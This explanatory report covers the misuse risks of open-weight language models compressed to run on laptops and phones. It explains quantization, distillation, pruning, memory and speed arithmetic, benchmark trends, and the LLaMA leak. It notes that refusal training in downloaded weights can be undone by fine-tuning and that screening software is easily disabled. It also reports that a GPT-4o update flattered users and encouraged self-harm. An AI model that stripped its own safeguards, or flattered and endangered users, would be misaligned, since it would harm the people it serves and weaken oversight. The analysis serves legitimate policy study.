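# Misuse risks of openly released compressed language models that run on consumer hardware

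## Hosted models, downloadable models and the safeguards each can carry

Most people use large language models through a company's website or app. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on servers that their makers control. Other developers, including Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek, have published models as files that people can download and run on their own machines. Some of these models fit on a laptop, a gaming computer or a phone, usually because engineers have compressed them. When a model runs on a user's own machine, its developer cannot see what people ask it, block its answers or take the model back. This makes some kinds of misuse harder to stop, but people disagree about how much harm it adds and what anyone should do about it.

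### What is in the file

A model file holds billions of numbers, called parameters or weights. During training, the developer's computers adjust these numbers repeatedly until the model predicts its training text well. In a talk that earthli's *Simon Willison on LLMs* quotes, the programmer Simon Willison described a 4.2-gigabyte model file on his own computer: "If you open up that file, it's just numbers."

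A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words and average about three quarters of an English word. To run a model, a computer loads the weights into memory and turns the user's text into tokens. It then uses the weights to calculate how likely each possible next token is, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. Writing a 300-word email takes about 400 repetitions. The computer can do all of this without an internet connection or the developer's cooperation.

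Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence on AI risks. People who download a model's weights get the result of its training and pay only for the hardware and electricity to run it.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. Many people call such models "open source", but that term properly also covers the training data and code, which developers seldom publish. None of the sixteen notable open releases covered in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) came with the full account of training data that the standard definition of open source requires. This difference matters a great deal for research, since nobody can reproduce a model from its weights alone, but it hardly matters for misuse, because a person needs only the weights to run or change the model.

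### One request, two routes

A novelist or a fraudster could ask a model for a message in which a son begs his parents for money to get out of trouble.

When someone uses a hosted model, their request is tied to an account and sent to the provider's servers. Screening software may check the request before the model processes it and the answer before the user sees it. The provider may log both, and its staff may read exchanges that the software flags. Some business customers have contracts under which the provider normally stores nothing, but OpenAI reserves the right to keep flagged content and have people review it when it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks. Customers who use OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud are subject to Microsoft's own abuse monitoring, which can lead to suspension.

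How much customer data a provider sees is partly a commercial choice. Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic's Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative* reports that Anthropic requires 30 days of data storage for models such as Mythos 5 and Fable 5. OpenAI, by contrast, has designed a system that alerts it to a type of suspicious activity without passing on the customer's text.

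When a model runs locally, the request and the answer stay on the user's machine. The user needs no account, and there is no log unless the user's own software keeps one. Neither the developer nor the operator of the website that supplied the file learns that anyone made the request. If the user then sends a fraudulent message the model wrote, an email provider or a bank may notice something, but by that time the fraud is under way.

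Privacy is a large part of the appeal of downloadable models. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, lists private hosting first among the benefits of open weights. A hospital can use a local model on patient records without sending them to anyone, but a fraudster who runs one gets the same privacy.

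People often run open-weight models on rented servers, so open weights do not by themselves make use invisible. The company that owns the servers may keep records, as The Counterfactual's *The Open-Weight Problem* also acknowledges. The largest open-weight models need hardware that few people own, so Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, expect well-resourced groups to account for most of the misuse risk from them. Compression matters because it can make a model small enough to run on a laptop, without rented servers.

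### Safeguards in the weights and around the model

Developers can make a model harder to misuse in several ways. Some change its weights, and the rest depend on an intermediary between the user and the model.

| Safeguard | How it works | Where it sits |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Extra training makes the model decline harmful requests | In the weights |
| Filtered training data | The developer removes hazardous text before training, so the model does not learn from it | In the weights |
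| Accounts and identity checks | The provider ties each request to a customer | Around the model |
| Rate limits | The provider caps how much one customer can ask for in a given time | Around the model |
| Content screening | Separate software checks requests and answers, and blocks some | Around the model |
| Logs and review | The provider keeps records and looks for patterns of abuse | Around the model |
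| Bans | The provider closes an abuser's account | Around the model |
| Withdrawal and repair | The provider corrects a faulty model or switches it off for everyone | Around the model |

Refusal training and training-data filtering are the only safeguards built into a downloaded model. A developer can publish screening software alongside the weights, and honest businesses may want to use it. But Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that anyone who holds the model can trivially switch the software off. Tse and colleagues call safety training the only mitigation that still applies after release. This is slightly too strong, since they elsewhere rate data filtering among the most durable defences available.

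A safeguard built into a downloadable model may not last, because anyone who downloads the model can train it further, and that training can undo the developer's work. AISI describes refusal training as often easy to reverse for someone with the weights. Filtering the training data is different because it leaves no suppressed knowledge in the file to recover, although a user can still supply the missing information from outside.

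Hosted models can still be misused. Users find wordings that get past the safeguards, and some providers let customers fine-tune a hosted model (train it further on their own examples), which can also weaken its refusals. The main advantage of hosting is that a provider that discovers the problem can close the account, or tighten screening or retrain the model for every user. The developer of a downloadable model has to build in safeguards before release, because it can't change copies that people have already downloaded.

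### Why a release is permanent

Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI releases that show the difference between hosted and downloadable models. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. Later that year, it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which people came to download more than 3 million times a month from the hosting platform Hugging Face. If a comparable fault had turned up in that model, OpenAI could have published a corrected file and asked people to use it, but it could not have replaced the copies they already had.

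Removing a file from a hosting platform puts a real obstacle in the way of casual users, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, but a motivated person can still get a copy that somebody else has stored or uploaded elsewhere. A company can release a closed model whenever it likes, but nobody can reverse the release. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a paper on the governance of advanced open-weight models, uses the phrase "no undo button" to describe this.

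Permanence helps researchers and small firms that build on downloaded weights, because they know that no company will alter or retire the model. But it also means the developer has to judge the risk at release, before anyone knows what other people will manage to do with the model. If it later proves dangerous, the only remedies left are defences elsewhere in society, such as better spam filters or more secure software. These defences have to work across borders because copies of the model can spread to any country. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accordingly treats the risks of open-weight models as a matter of mutual interest between countries.

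### Misuse and marginal risk

Misuse here means deliberately using a model to cause harm. It excludes accidents, such as when a company fine-tunes a model for customer service and unintentionally weakens its refusals. It also excludes unintended harms caused by a model's own faults.

Marginal risk is the risk a release adds beyond what existing models and other technologies already allow. A model that can write fraudulent emails adds little marginal risk if free tools write equally good ones, even when the total damage from such emails is enormous. The measure depends heavily on the baseline. Comparing each new model only with the one before it can make every increase in risk look acceptable, even when the increases add up to a large one. Regulators still disagree about how to handle this.

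### From GPT-2 to LLaMA, 2019 to 2023

The argument over releasing model weights began before ChatGPT. The models in the history below were much weaker than those that run on a good laptop in 2026.

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters that could continue a passage coherently for a page or more. The company withheld the full model. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) lists the uses it feared: misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or fake social media posts, and spam and phishing (messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money). OpenAI instead published a version with 117 million parameters, then one with 345 million in May, and shared the larger versions with selected partners. It called this approach staged release, and it was meant to let people study each size before the next one came out.

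OpenAI was already making arguments about marginal risk to justify each new stage of release, though it did not use the term. One reason it gave for the May release was that many other groups could train a similar model. Before the full model's release in November, researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of 10. The full model scored 6.91 and the next largest 6.72, and OpenAI cited the small difference as a reason to release the full model.

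Another group of partners, at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, fine-tuned GPT-2 to write propaganda for four extremist ideologies, showing that extremists could do the same. After nine months of staged release, OpenAI reported no strong evidence of actual misuse, but added that it could not be aware of every threat. That caveat applies to any model people run privately.

On 24 February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four models of 7 to 65 billion parameters. Researchers could apply for the weights under a licence that barred commercial use, and Meta would decide case by case. Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) gives preventing misuse as one reason for these conditions. Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online* recounts that on 3 March, a week after the announcement, someone posted the files on the forum 4chan as a torrent, a form of file sharing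 with no central server to shut down. Meta thereby lost its main safeguard, which was control over who received the files.

LLaMA had few other safeguards. In June 2023, US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal complained to Meta in a letter, which Hawley's office published as *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (2023). In one of their examples, they reported that LLaMA wrote a letter in which the sender pretends to be the recipient's son and begs for money, a request that ChatGPT refused.

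At first the leaked weights were of limited use to anyone without costly equipment. Models in the class of GPT-3, OpenAI's much larger successor to GPT-2, usually needed several specialised processors costing $8,000 or more each. On 10 March Georgi Gerganov, a programmer in Bulgaria, released llama.cpp, free software for running LLaMA on a MacBook. It used quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits, to shrink the 7-billion-parameter model to 4 gigabytes. In *Large language models are having their Stable Diffusion moment*, Willison (2023) described running that version on his laptop the same night and the 13-billion-parameter one the next morning. Meta reported that the larger model outperformed GPT-3 on most tests.

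Within three more days other hobbyists had the smallest LLaMA working on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, and on a Pixel 6 phone. The phone took 26 seconds per token, so a 300-word email would have taken nearly three hours, too slow to be practical for fraud. But the obstacle was now speed, which better software and newer phones could be expected to improve. Willison saw the consequence at once, writing that companies like OpenAI had had some limited ability to control how people used these models and that now "even those controls are gone."

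By November 2026 Willison (2026) was running a 27-billion-parameter model on his laptop and using it to interpret the weights of other models. A capable model that is small, copied and unobserved may worsen some harms, but not all. A fraudster who already writes persuasive letters gains little from running a model privately to write them, but someone whom a refusal or a closed account would have stopped may gain a lot.

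## How a language model is shrunk to fit a laptop or phone

The 4-gigabyte LLaMA that Willison ran on his laptop in 2023 was quantized, and quantization is still the usual way to fit a language model onto consumer hardware. Developers also train small models on the outputs of stronger ones (distillation) and remove parts of a model that contribute little (pruning). All three methods save memory and usually make the model faster, but they tend to make its answers somewhat worse.

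### Rounding the weights

Developers usually publish each weight as a 16-bit number, which can take about 65,000 values. A 4-bit number can take only 16 values, such as the whole numbers from −8 to 7. Quantization software converts the weights from 16-bit to 4-bit by picking a scale, dividing each weight by it and rounding the result.

Suppose the weights are 0.42, −0.17, 0.88 and −0.61. The largest is 0.88 and the largest whole number available is 7, so the scale is 0.88/7, or about 0.126. The file stores the scale and four small whole numbers. When the model runs, the computer multiplies each whole number by the scale to approximate the original weight.

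| Original weight | Divided by the scale | Rounded | Multiplied back | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.42 | 3.34 | 3 | 0.377 | −0.043 |
| −0.17 | −1.35 | −1 | −0.126 | +0.044 |
| 0.88 | 7.00 | 7 | 0.880 | 0 |
| −0.61 | −4.85 | −5 | −0.629 | −0.019 |

The second weight has lost about a quarter of its size, but a model adds up thousands of products of weights at each step, and errors in opposite directions partly cancel.

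*Which Quantization Should I Use?* (Kurt, 2026) tested 13 of the formats in llama.cpp, the free program that Gerganov released in 2023. In the simplest 4-bit format, each block of 32 weights shares one 16-bit scale. This adds half a bit per weight, so "4-bit" weights take about 4.5 bits each.

Kurt also gives a formula for the expected error. If the largest weight in a block has size a, and each weight is stored in b bits, the gap between neighbouring levels is about 2a / (2^b − 1). The average squared error is the gap squared, divided by 12. One extra bit roughly halves the gap, which cuts this error to about a quarter.

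### Why one large weight does damage

The gap also grows with the largest weight. If the third weight above were 8.8 instead of 0.88, the scale would be 1.26 and the other three weights would all round to zero. Language models contain outliers like this, and much quantization research is about handling them.

Small blocks limit the error an outlier causes, because it affects only the weights that share its scale. Newer llama.cpp formats group weights into larger blocks of 256, each with several scales, and often compress the scales too. *SpQR* (2023) introduced a method that stores the weights that cause the largest errors separately, at higher precision.

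Other methods alter the weights before or during rounding. Lian, Krichene and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization Inflates Reasoning*, list several of them:

- **Scaling** enlarges the weights that matter most to the output before rounding, so that they lose less.
- **Rotation** multiplies the weights by a matrix that spreads a large value over many smaller ones. The computer reverses the operation when the model runs.
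- **Codebooks** replace the evenly spaced levels with a list of values that suits the weights better.
- **Reconstruction** tries to preserve each layer's output instead of each individual weight.

The best-known reconstruction method is GPTQ, from 2022. *ThinkBit* (Sukthanker and Cameron, 2026) explains that GPTQ rounds one column of weights at a time and adjusts the remaining columns to make up for the error.

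These methods need little or no further training. In quantization-aware training, by contrast, the developer continues to train the model with the rounding applied, so that the weights adapt to it. This takes much more computation for a large model, but below 4 bits the model may be unusable without it.

### How much memory a model needs

The memory that the weights take up is easy to work out:

memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per weight ÷ 8

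A model with 8 billion parameters needs 16 gigabytes (GB) of memory at 16 bits per weight, which is all the memory many laptops have. At 4.5 bits per weight, it needs 4.5 GB. The same compression shrinks a 32-billion-parameter model from 64 GB to 18 GB, so it fits on a single gaming card with 24 GB of memory instead of needing a workstation.

Real files are often a little larger, because most formats keep some parts of the model at higher precision. Kurt's 4-bit versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B are 4.7 to 5.1 GB. The bit count in a file's label becomes less reliable at lower precision. Sukthanker and Cameron found that popular "2-bit" files of one 1.7-billion-parameter model took between 2.8 and 3.6 bits per parameter.

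Long conversations need extra memory. For every token in the conversation, the computer keeps a set of intermediate results so that it does not have to calculate them again. Programmers call this store the key-value cache, and its size is:

2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × bytes per number × tokens

Layers are the successive stages of calculation in a model, and heads are the parts of a layer that relate each token to earlier ones. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, each with 8 key-value heads. For each token, every one of these heads stores a key and a value, each made up of 128 numbers. At 2 bytes per number, each token takes about 131,000 bytes of memory. A conversation of 8,000 tokens adds about 1 GB. One of 128,000 tokens, the model's maximum, adds about 17 GB, nearly four times as much as the 4-bit weights.

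Osman (2026) points out in *The Desktop Frontier* that a laptop that can run a model may still lack the memory for the model's full advertised conversation length, because the model keeps a cache that grows with the conversation. Researchers are also compressing this cache, and *RateQuant* (2026) proposes one way to quantize it. The cache restricts long tasks, such as working through a large body of code, but hardly matters for writing short fraudulent messages.

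### What limits speed

For each token it writes, the computer has to read the model's weights from memory. When one person uses a model, this reading usually takes longer than the arithmetic, so memory bandwidth (the amount of data the machine can read per second) sets a ceiling on speed:

tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ bytes of weights read per token

A laptop that reads 120 GB per second can produce at most about 27 tokens per second with the 4-bit version of the 8-billion-parameter model, which takes up 4.5 GB. At that rate, a 300-word email takes about 15 seconds. With the 16-bit version, the maximum is 7.5 tokens per second, and the email takes nearly a minute. *Small, personalized language models as a meaningful step* (Raffel, 2025) calls it a "happy accident" that one person's use of a model depends on bandwidth, because ordinary machines have enough of it.

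Figures from PrismML, a Californian company that makes heavily compressed models, fit the formula well. PrismML (2026) reports that, on Apple's M5 Max chip, a 3.9 GB version of a 27-billion-parameter model generates 87 tokens per second and a 5.9 GB version generates 58. Multiplying size by speed gives about 340 GB per second in both cases.

Compression does not always speed up a model as much as it shrinks it. When Kurt ran Llama 3.1 8B on server processors without a graphics card, the 4-bit versions were less than a third the size of the 16-bit version but only about 1.5 to 2.4 times as fast, generating between 4.4 and 6.8 tokens per second compared with 2.8.

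### Mixture of experts

A mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks, called experts, and a small router that selects only a few of them to process each token. The computer therefore reads fewer weights per token, but it still has to store every expert because the next token may need different ones.

Qwen3-30B-A3B, an Alibaba model, has 30 billion parameters and uses about 3 billion of them per token. The table compares it with dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, on the same 120 GB-per-second laptop, assuming the laptop has enough memory to hold each model.

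| Model | Bits per weight | Memory for weights | Speed ceiling, tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion, dense | 16 | 16 GB | 7.5 |
| 8 billion, dense | 4.5 | 4.5 GB | 27 |
| 32 billion, dense | 16 | 64 GB | 1.9 |
| 32 billion, dense | 4.5 | 18 GB | 6.7 |
| 30 billion, 3 billion active | 4.5 | 17 GB | 71 |

*Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026) reports that a version of this model used 61.8 GB of memory at 16 bits and 20.5 GB at 4 bits. A 3-billion-parameter model would need about 6 GB at 16 bits, so storage depends on the total number of parameters, not the number active.

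This design suits laptops with plenty of fairly slow memory, but it's less useful on phones, where memory is scarce. Osman compares two other Alibaba models, one with 397 billion parameters that uses 17 billion per token, and a dense model with 27 billion. At 4.5 bits per parameter, the first would take about 223 GB and the second about 15 GB, although the second uses more parameters per token.

### Distillation

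Quantization keeps a model's structure but stores its numbers less precisely. In distillation, a developer trains a smaller model, called the student, to imitate a stronger one, called the teacher.

At each point in a text, both models give a probability to every possible next token. Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are. A common choice is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

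loss = sum over all possible next tokens of p × log(p / q)

Here p is the teacher's probability for a token and q is the student's. The developer averages the loss over every position in the training text. Suppose the teacher gives three possible next tokens probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the student gives them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Using natural logarithms, the loss is 0.236 − 0.081 − 0.069, or about 0.085. It would be zero if the student's probabilities matched the teacher's. The student learns from the teacher's probabilities for the second and third tokens as well as the first, so each example carries more information than the text alone.

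Developers can do this only if they can see the teacher's probabilities. If they have only its text, as is often the case with a hosted model, they train the student to predict that text. The loss at each position is then −log q for the token in the teacher's text.

Distillation can also partly repair a quantized model, with the original as the teacher. Sukthanker and Cameron quantized a 1.7-billion-parameter model to about 2 bits, and its score on a set of 500 competition mathematics problems fell from 91.2% to 14.8%. They then left the rounded numbers unchanged and trained only the scales and a few other settings to match the original's probabilities, which raised the score to 47.5%.

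What a student model learns depends on its training examples. When Sukthanker and Cameron trained a 2-bit model with 8 billion parameters on long worked solutions, its mathematics score rose from 86.6% to 92.2%, but its score on a programming test fell from 53% to 47%. Small models also have less capacity to learn. Cersosimo (2026), in *Democratizing AI with Small Language Models*, fine-tuned several models on short multiple-choice tasks. A model with 3 billion parameters improved from 66% to 93%, while one with 135 million improved only from 26% to 31%. Cersosimo trained the models on correct answers rather than a teacher's outputs, but a distilled model can run into the same limit.

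### Pruning

Pruning removes weights altogether. In one version, software sets the least important individual weights to zero. The file then has to record which weights remain, which uses up some of the space saved. If half the weights in a 4-bit model are removed and the file uses one bit per original weight to mark which remain, the average falls from 4 bits to 3, a saving of only a quarter.

Removing whole layers avoids this bookkeeping and also speeds the model up, but the model loses everything those layers contributed, and developers usually have to train it further to recover some of the loss. Researchers have also tried methods meant to lose less. *Beyond Adjacent Layers* (2026) fuses layers instead of deleting them, and *3BASiL* (2026) replaces a large grid of weights with a grid of mostly zeros plus a compact approximation.

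Storing each weight in 4.5 bits instead of 16 saves 72% of the memory and keeps every weight, though less precisely. To save as much by deleting layers, a developer would have to remove nearly three quarters of the model. That helps explain why people who run models at home mostly use quantization. Developers can also combine the methods. *Differentiable Bit-Widths* (2026) describes a single process that chooses both what to prune and how finely to round.

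### How much quality is lost

Models with 4 billion or more parameters usually lose little performance when compressed to 4 bits. Kurt tested Llama 3.1 8B on mathematics, common sense, general knowledge, truthfulness and following instructions. Its average score across the five tests was 69.5 at 16 bits, 69.2 in a good 4-bit format and 65.5 in the most heavily compressed 3-bit format. The model stayed within a point of its original score in nearly all the 4-bit formats Kurt tried.

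Small models lose more performance to quantization than large ones do. In *Quantization Degradation in Large Language Models*, Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026) ran more than 800 evaluations across five families of models. The table gives their results for Alibaba's Qwen3 models after quantization with GPTQ. Each figure is the percentage of the original model's performance that remained, after subtracting the score expected from random guessing.

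| Bits per weight | 0.6 billion | 1.7 billion | 4 billion | 8 billion | 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 100.7 | 100.8 | 100.1 | 100.2 | 100.1 |
| 4 | 70.8 | 80.7 | 95.4 | 95.9 | 98.1 |
| 3 | 30.6 | 44.2 | 72.4 | 81.2 | 87.9 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 3.6 | 2.5 | 2.2 | 8.4 |

Compression reduces performance more on reasoning than on common-sense questions. At 3 bits, the 1.7-billion-parameter model kept 70% of its performance on common-sense questions but 24% on reasoning. The loss also depends on the compression method. Going from 4 bits to 3 lowered performance by a median of 43.7 percentage points with plain rounding and 5.9 with the method from *SpQR*.

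The 2-bit models in the bottom row of the table perform poorly, but they were made without retraining. Quantization-aware training, which does retrain the model, has produced much better results in 2026. *What Makes Low-Bit Quantization-Aware Training Work for Reasoning LLMs?* (2026) reports that a 4-billion-parameter model at 2 bits solved 5% of the 500 mathematics problems after GPTQ and 78% after retraining. For a 1.7-billion-parameter model at 3 bits, *Right On Q* (2026) reports an average score of 60.8 over nine benchmarks, compared with 16.1 with GPTQ and 67.6 for the original model.

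In October 2026, Sukthanker and Cameron went further and cut an 8-billion-parameter model from 16.4 GB to 2.08 GB. It still solved 92% of the mathematics problems, down from 97%. On AIME, a much harder mathematics competition, its score fell from 71% to 47%.

Average benchmark scores can hide losses like that one. PrismML reports that its 3.9 GB model, which has 27 billion parameters and uses about one bit per weight, keeps more than 90% of the original's benchmark performance. Sukthanker and Cameron, who have a competing method, tested the company's smaller 1-bit model, which has 8 billion parameters. It averaged 62.0 on seven general benchmarks, against 70.7 for the uncompressed model they compared it with, but scored only 12.6% on AIME, against 71.2%. The 27-billion-parameter model may well lose less, since larger models generally do. Someone misusing a model to produce fluent text loses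 much less from this kind of compression than someone who needs a long chain of correct reasoning.

Quantization can also make reasoning models take longer to answer. These models write out intermediate steps first, and Lian and colleagues found that quantized ones often write more of them. A 4-billion-parameter model took 285 seconds to complete one benchmark at 16 bits and 292 seconds at 4 bits, even though the 4-bit version produced each token faster. At 3 bits, two of the quantization methods they tried made the model's reasoning almost four times as long on average. Quantization can also prevent small models from reaching an answer. In Sukthanker and Cameron's tests, a 1.7-billion-parameter model finished its reasoning 99% of the time at full precision, but several 2-bit versions finished only 55% to 88% of the time.

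Quantization also sometimes causes large accuracy losses that the number of bits does not explain. *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* (2025) found typical losses of 1% to 4% at 4 and 8 bits, but one 8-bit model lost 17% on a test of judging whether film reviews were positive. In *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records*, the accuracy of one 70-billion-parameter model dropped from 94.8% to 11.2% at 8 bits, probably because the quantization scheme suited it badly. Accuracy tests like these do not measure whether a quantized model still refuses harmful requests.

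Someone with a fixed amount of memory often has to choose between a heavily compressed large model and an uncompressed small one. In Sukthanker and Cameron's results, the large model usually does better. Their 14-billion-parameter model, compressed to 3.74 GB, scored 58% on AIME, while an uncompressed 1.7-billion-parameter model of about the same size scored 41%. The advantage disappears among the very smallest models. On the easier mathematics test, a 0.6-billion-parameter model at 8 bits did slightly better than their 1.7-billion-parameter model at 2 bits, though its file was somewhat larger.

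### Two meanings of compression

So far, "compression" has meant shrinking one particular model. People also use the word when a newer model matches an older one with fewer parameters, thanks to better training data and methods.

A study in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, which Osman summarises, measured the second kind. It compared 51 open models on five benchmarks and found that the number of parameters needed for a given score halved about every three and a half months. At that pace, a model released a year later would need about one-eleventh as many parameters for the same score. The study covered models before their final training as assistants, and the trend may not continue or apply to every kind of task. Osman, whose company helps people run models locally, also has a commercial interest in the idea.

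A developer who trains a new small model can decide again what to leave out of the training data and how to train refusals, but the original developer has no say when somebody else shrinks an existing model. Alibaba's Qwen3.6 27B needs about 54 GB at 16 bits, far more than any phone can hold in memory. In July 2026, PrismML released a 3.9 GB version as a free download and reported a speed of 11 tokens per second on an iPhone 17 Pro. At that speed, a 300-word email would take about 36 seconds, compared with nearly three hours for the much smaller LLaMA on a phone in 2023. Apple was soon in early talks with PrismML about its technology, according to *Apple eyes PrismML's on-device AI for the iPhone* (Constantin, 2026).

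A developer that releases a model's weights can't count on their size to keep them off consumer hardware. Anyone can compress the public files, and compression methods improve after the release.

### What compression researchers say about misuse

Many conferences and journals ask machine-learning researchers to say how their work might do harm. Compression researchers' answers vary widely, even when their methods are similar.

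The compression paper *Differentiable Bit-Widths* states that the work "has no societal impact", and *3BASiL* includes a similar statement. *The Geometry of LLM Quantization* (2025) addresses whether others could use its methods to cause harm and identifies no such use.

Other papers argue, in essence, that their work adds no risk beyond that of the models themselves. *SpQR* (2023) acknowledged that people can use language models to do serious harm, but judged its own marginal impact "positive or neutral" because the models it compressed were already public. *HCInfer* (2026), which describes a system for running models on limited hardware, likewise claims a neutral effect on risk because it leaves the models' capabilities unchanged.

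Compression changes who can use a model and where, since people may no longer need a rented server to run it, but it adds no new abilities. *Chameleon* (2026), a paper on quantizing image generators, says that smaller models are easier to run outside the monitoring that a hosted service provides, but that the benefits outweigh the risk.

*Learning Grouped Lattice Vector Quantizers for Low-Bit LLM Compression* (2025) lists disinformation, spam, malicious content and surveillance by cameras that run a small model themselves among the uses that compression makes easier. *Beyond Adjacent Layers* predicts only a marginal increase in misuse that was already possible with the full-sized model. *LoopQuant* (2026) warns that efficiency can help harmful uses and states that its tests measured performance and speed but not safety.

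In a July 2026 paper arguing for small local models, Cersosimo tests nine with at most 3 billion parameters each and concludes that some are already good enough for narrow jobs in organisations with little money. But Cersosimo writes in the impact statement that the properties that make these models attractive "also lower barriers to misuse", for instance by enabling harmful automation. A school or clinic could adopt the paper's recommended safeguards, which include checking outputs and auditing the model regularly, but a fraudster has no reason to.

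Reducing the hardware needed to fine-tune a model may matter as much as reducing the hardware needed to run it. Cersosimo used 4-bit quantization to cut the memory needed for training, and could then adapt the models on a single modest processor. *GRPO Training Dynamics for Small Language Models* (2026) warns that lower hardware requirements make it cheaper to build specialised tools for phishing, exploiting software flaws or mass-producing misinformation. However, its experiments used up to eight data-centre processors, so not all of this work can be done on a home computer yet.

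None of these statements is based on a count of actual misuse. They are short judgements by experts in making models efficient, and are more useful for showing how misuse might become easier than for estimating how much of it will happen. Raffel, a researcher who wants more people to use local models, names malicious use as his greater concern about open weights. He opposes keeping models closed, and would instead make safeguards so hard to undo that misuse takes too much computation to be worthwhile. Compression works against that aim because it keeps reducing the computing resources needed to run and retrain a model.

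## How capable the models on consumer hardware are

Models that fit on consumer hardware have improved quickly, but how far they trail hosted models depends heavily on the test. In 2025 the best of them matched hosted models from 6 to 12 months earlier on popular benchmarks. In late 2026, on a harder set of mostly private tests, they score less than a third as high as the leading hosted model.

### How fast the required size has fallen

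Puri (2026), in *Small models, big threats*, analysed results for more than 5,000 open-weight models on a public leaderboard run by Hugging Face. Puri, who works at the US research institute RAND, gave each model a score from 0% to 100%, the mean of six benchmarks:

score = (IFEval + BBH + MATH + GPQA + MuSR + MMLU-Pro) ÷ 6

IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions, and MATH consists of competition math problems. The other four test reasoning and knowledge, including graduate-level science in GPQA.

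The number of parameters needed to score 35% fell about tenfold in a year. It also fell sharply for the other scores Puri checked, from 30% to 50%, and the trend was similar on each benchmark separately. The rate is close to the one in the *Nature Machine Intelligence* study.

For each date, Puri defined the size "needed" to beat a given score as the 25th percentile of the sizes of the models that beat it, so about a quarter of those models are that size or smaller. For example, if eight models qualify, with 8, 14, 14, 32, 32, 70, 70 and 72 billion parameters, the 25th percentile is 14 billion. Using the 25th percentile instead of the smallest model prevents a single unusual result from setting the figure.

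But the 25th percentile also depends on which models people upload. If hobbyists add eight slightly altered copies of the 8-billion-parameter model, the figure drops to 8 billion, even though nobody has made a smaller capable model.

Benchmark scores can also mislead. Puri notes that many people suspect developers of overfitting, or tuning a model to popular tests so that it scores better than it performs in real use. The dates are also approximate, because Puri dated each model by the first upload of its configuration file. If a developer later uploaded an improved version to the same place, the better score would carry the earlier date, though Puri expects this to be rare.

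The data are also older than the paper, because Hugging Face's leaderboard ended in February 2025. The tenfold fall therefore mostly describes models from before then. The highest score on the leaderboard was 52%, so 35% was a middling result even at the time. Puri's figures show smaller models gaining ordinary abilities, but are weaker evidence about the most advanced abilities. The paper also simulates harmful campaigns run with models of this size.

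### Six to twelve months behind in 2025

In *Frontier AI performance becomes accessible on consumer hardware within a year* (2025), the research institute Epoch AI compared the best open-weight models that fit on one gaming graphics card with the best models of any kind. A top card, which cost under $2,500, could run models that matched the best models of 6 to 12 months earlier.

Epoch AI fitted a straight line to each group's best scores over time, then measured the average distance between the lines in months.

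| Benchmark | What it measures | Average lag |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 7.4 months |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge and reasoning across many subjects | 7.3 months |
| LM Arena | Which of two answers users prefer | 12.4 months |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | A composite of several tests | 6.3 months |

OpenAI's o1 scored 75% on GPQA-Diamond in December 2024, and a 32-billion-parameter model from LG scored 74% in July 2025. Even smaller models gained some of this ability through distillation. In May 2025 DeepSeek released an 8-billion-parameter model trained on the outputs of its much larger R1. The smaller model scored 61% on GPQA-Diamond and 74% on MMLU-Pro, nearly the same as OpenAI's o1-mini eight months earlier.

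The four measurements overlap, because the composite index included both GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro. Epoch AI warned that developers of small open models are more likely to optimise them for particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer. The longer lag on LM Arena, where users write their own questions, fits that warning. But consumer models were catching up there, gaining about 125 points a year compared with 80 for the leading models.

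A small model can match a leading hosted model on one test and fall far behind it on another. In Epoch AI's data, a 4-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Tencent, small enough to run on a phone, scored 61% on GPQA-Diamond in August 2025. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading hosted model in October 2024, had scored 60%. On MMLU-Pro, which covers more subjects, the Tencent model scored 52% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 77%.

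The result also depends on Epoch AI's assumptions of 4-bit weights and an 8,000-token conversation, under which a 32 GB card can hold a model of up to about 40 billion parameters. Reasoning models can write 20,000 tokens in a single answer, which increases the key-value cache from about 6.6 to 15 GiB (a GiB is slightly more than a GB). By the same arithmetic, that lowers the limit to about 25 billion parameters, unless the user also compresses the cache.

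### The best small models in December 2026

Epoch AI's 2025 figures are hard to update with the same tests. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, removed GPQA-Diamond from its index in September because the best models were scoring close to the maximum. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of its research, includes no new study of consumer hardware up to the end of October 2026.

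The best current comparison comes from version 5 of the index, which Artificial Analysis introduced in October 2026. It weights knowledge work, coding, science and general ability equally. For 60% of the index, either the questions are private or the answers are undisclosed, which makes overfitting harder.

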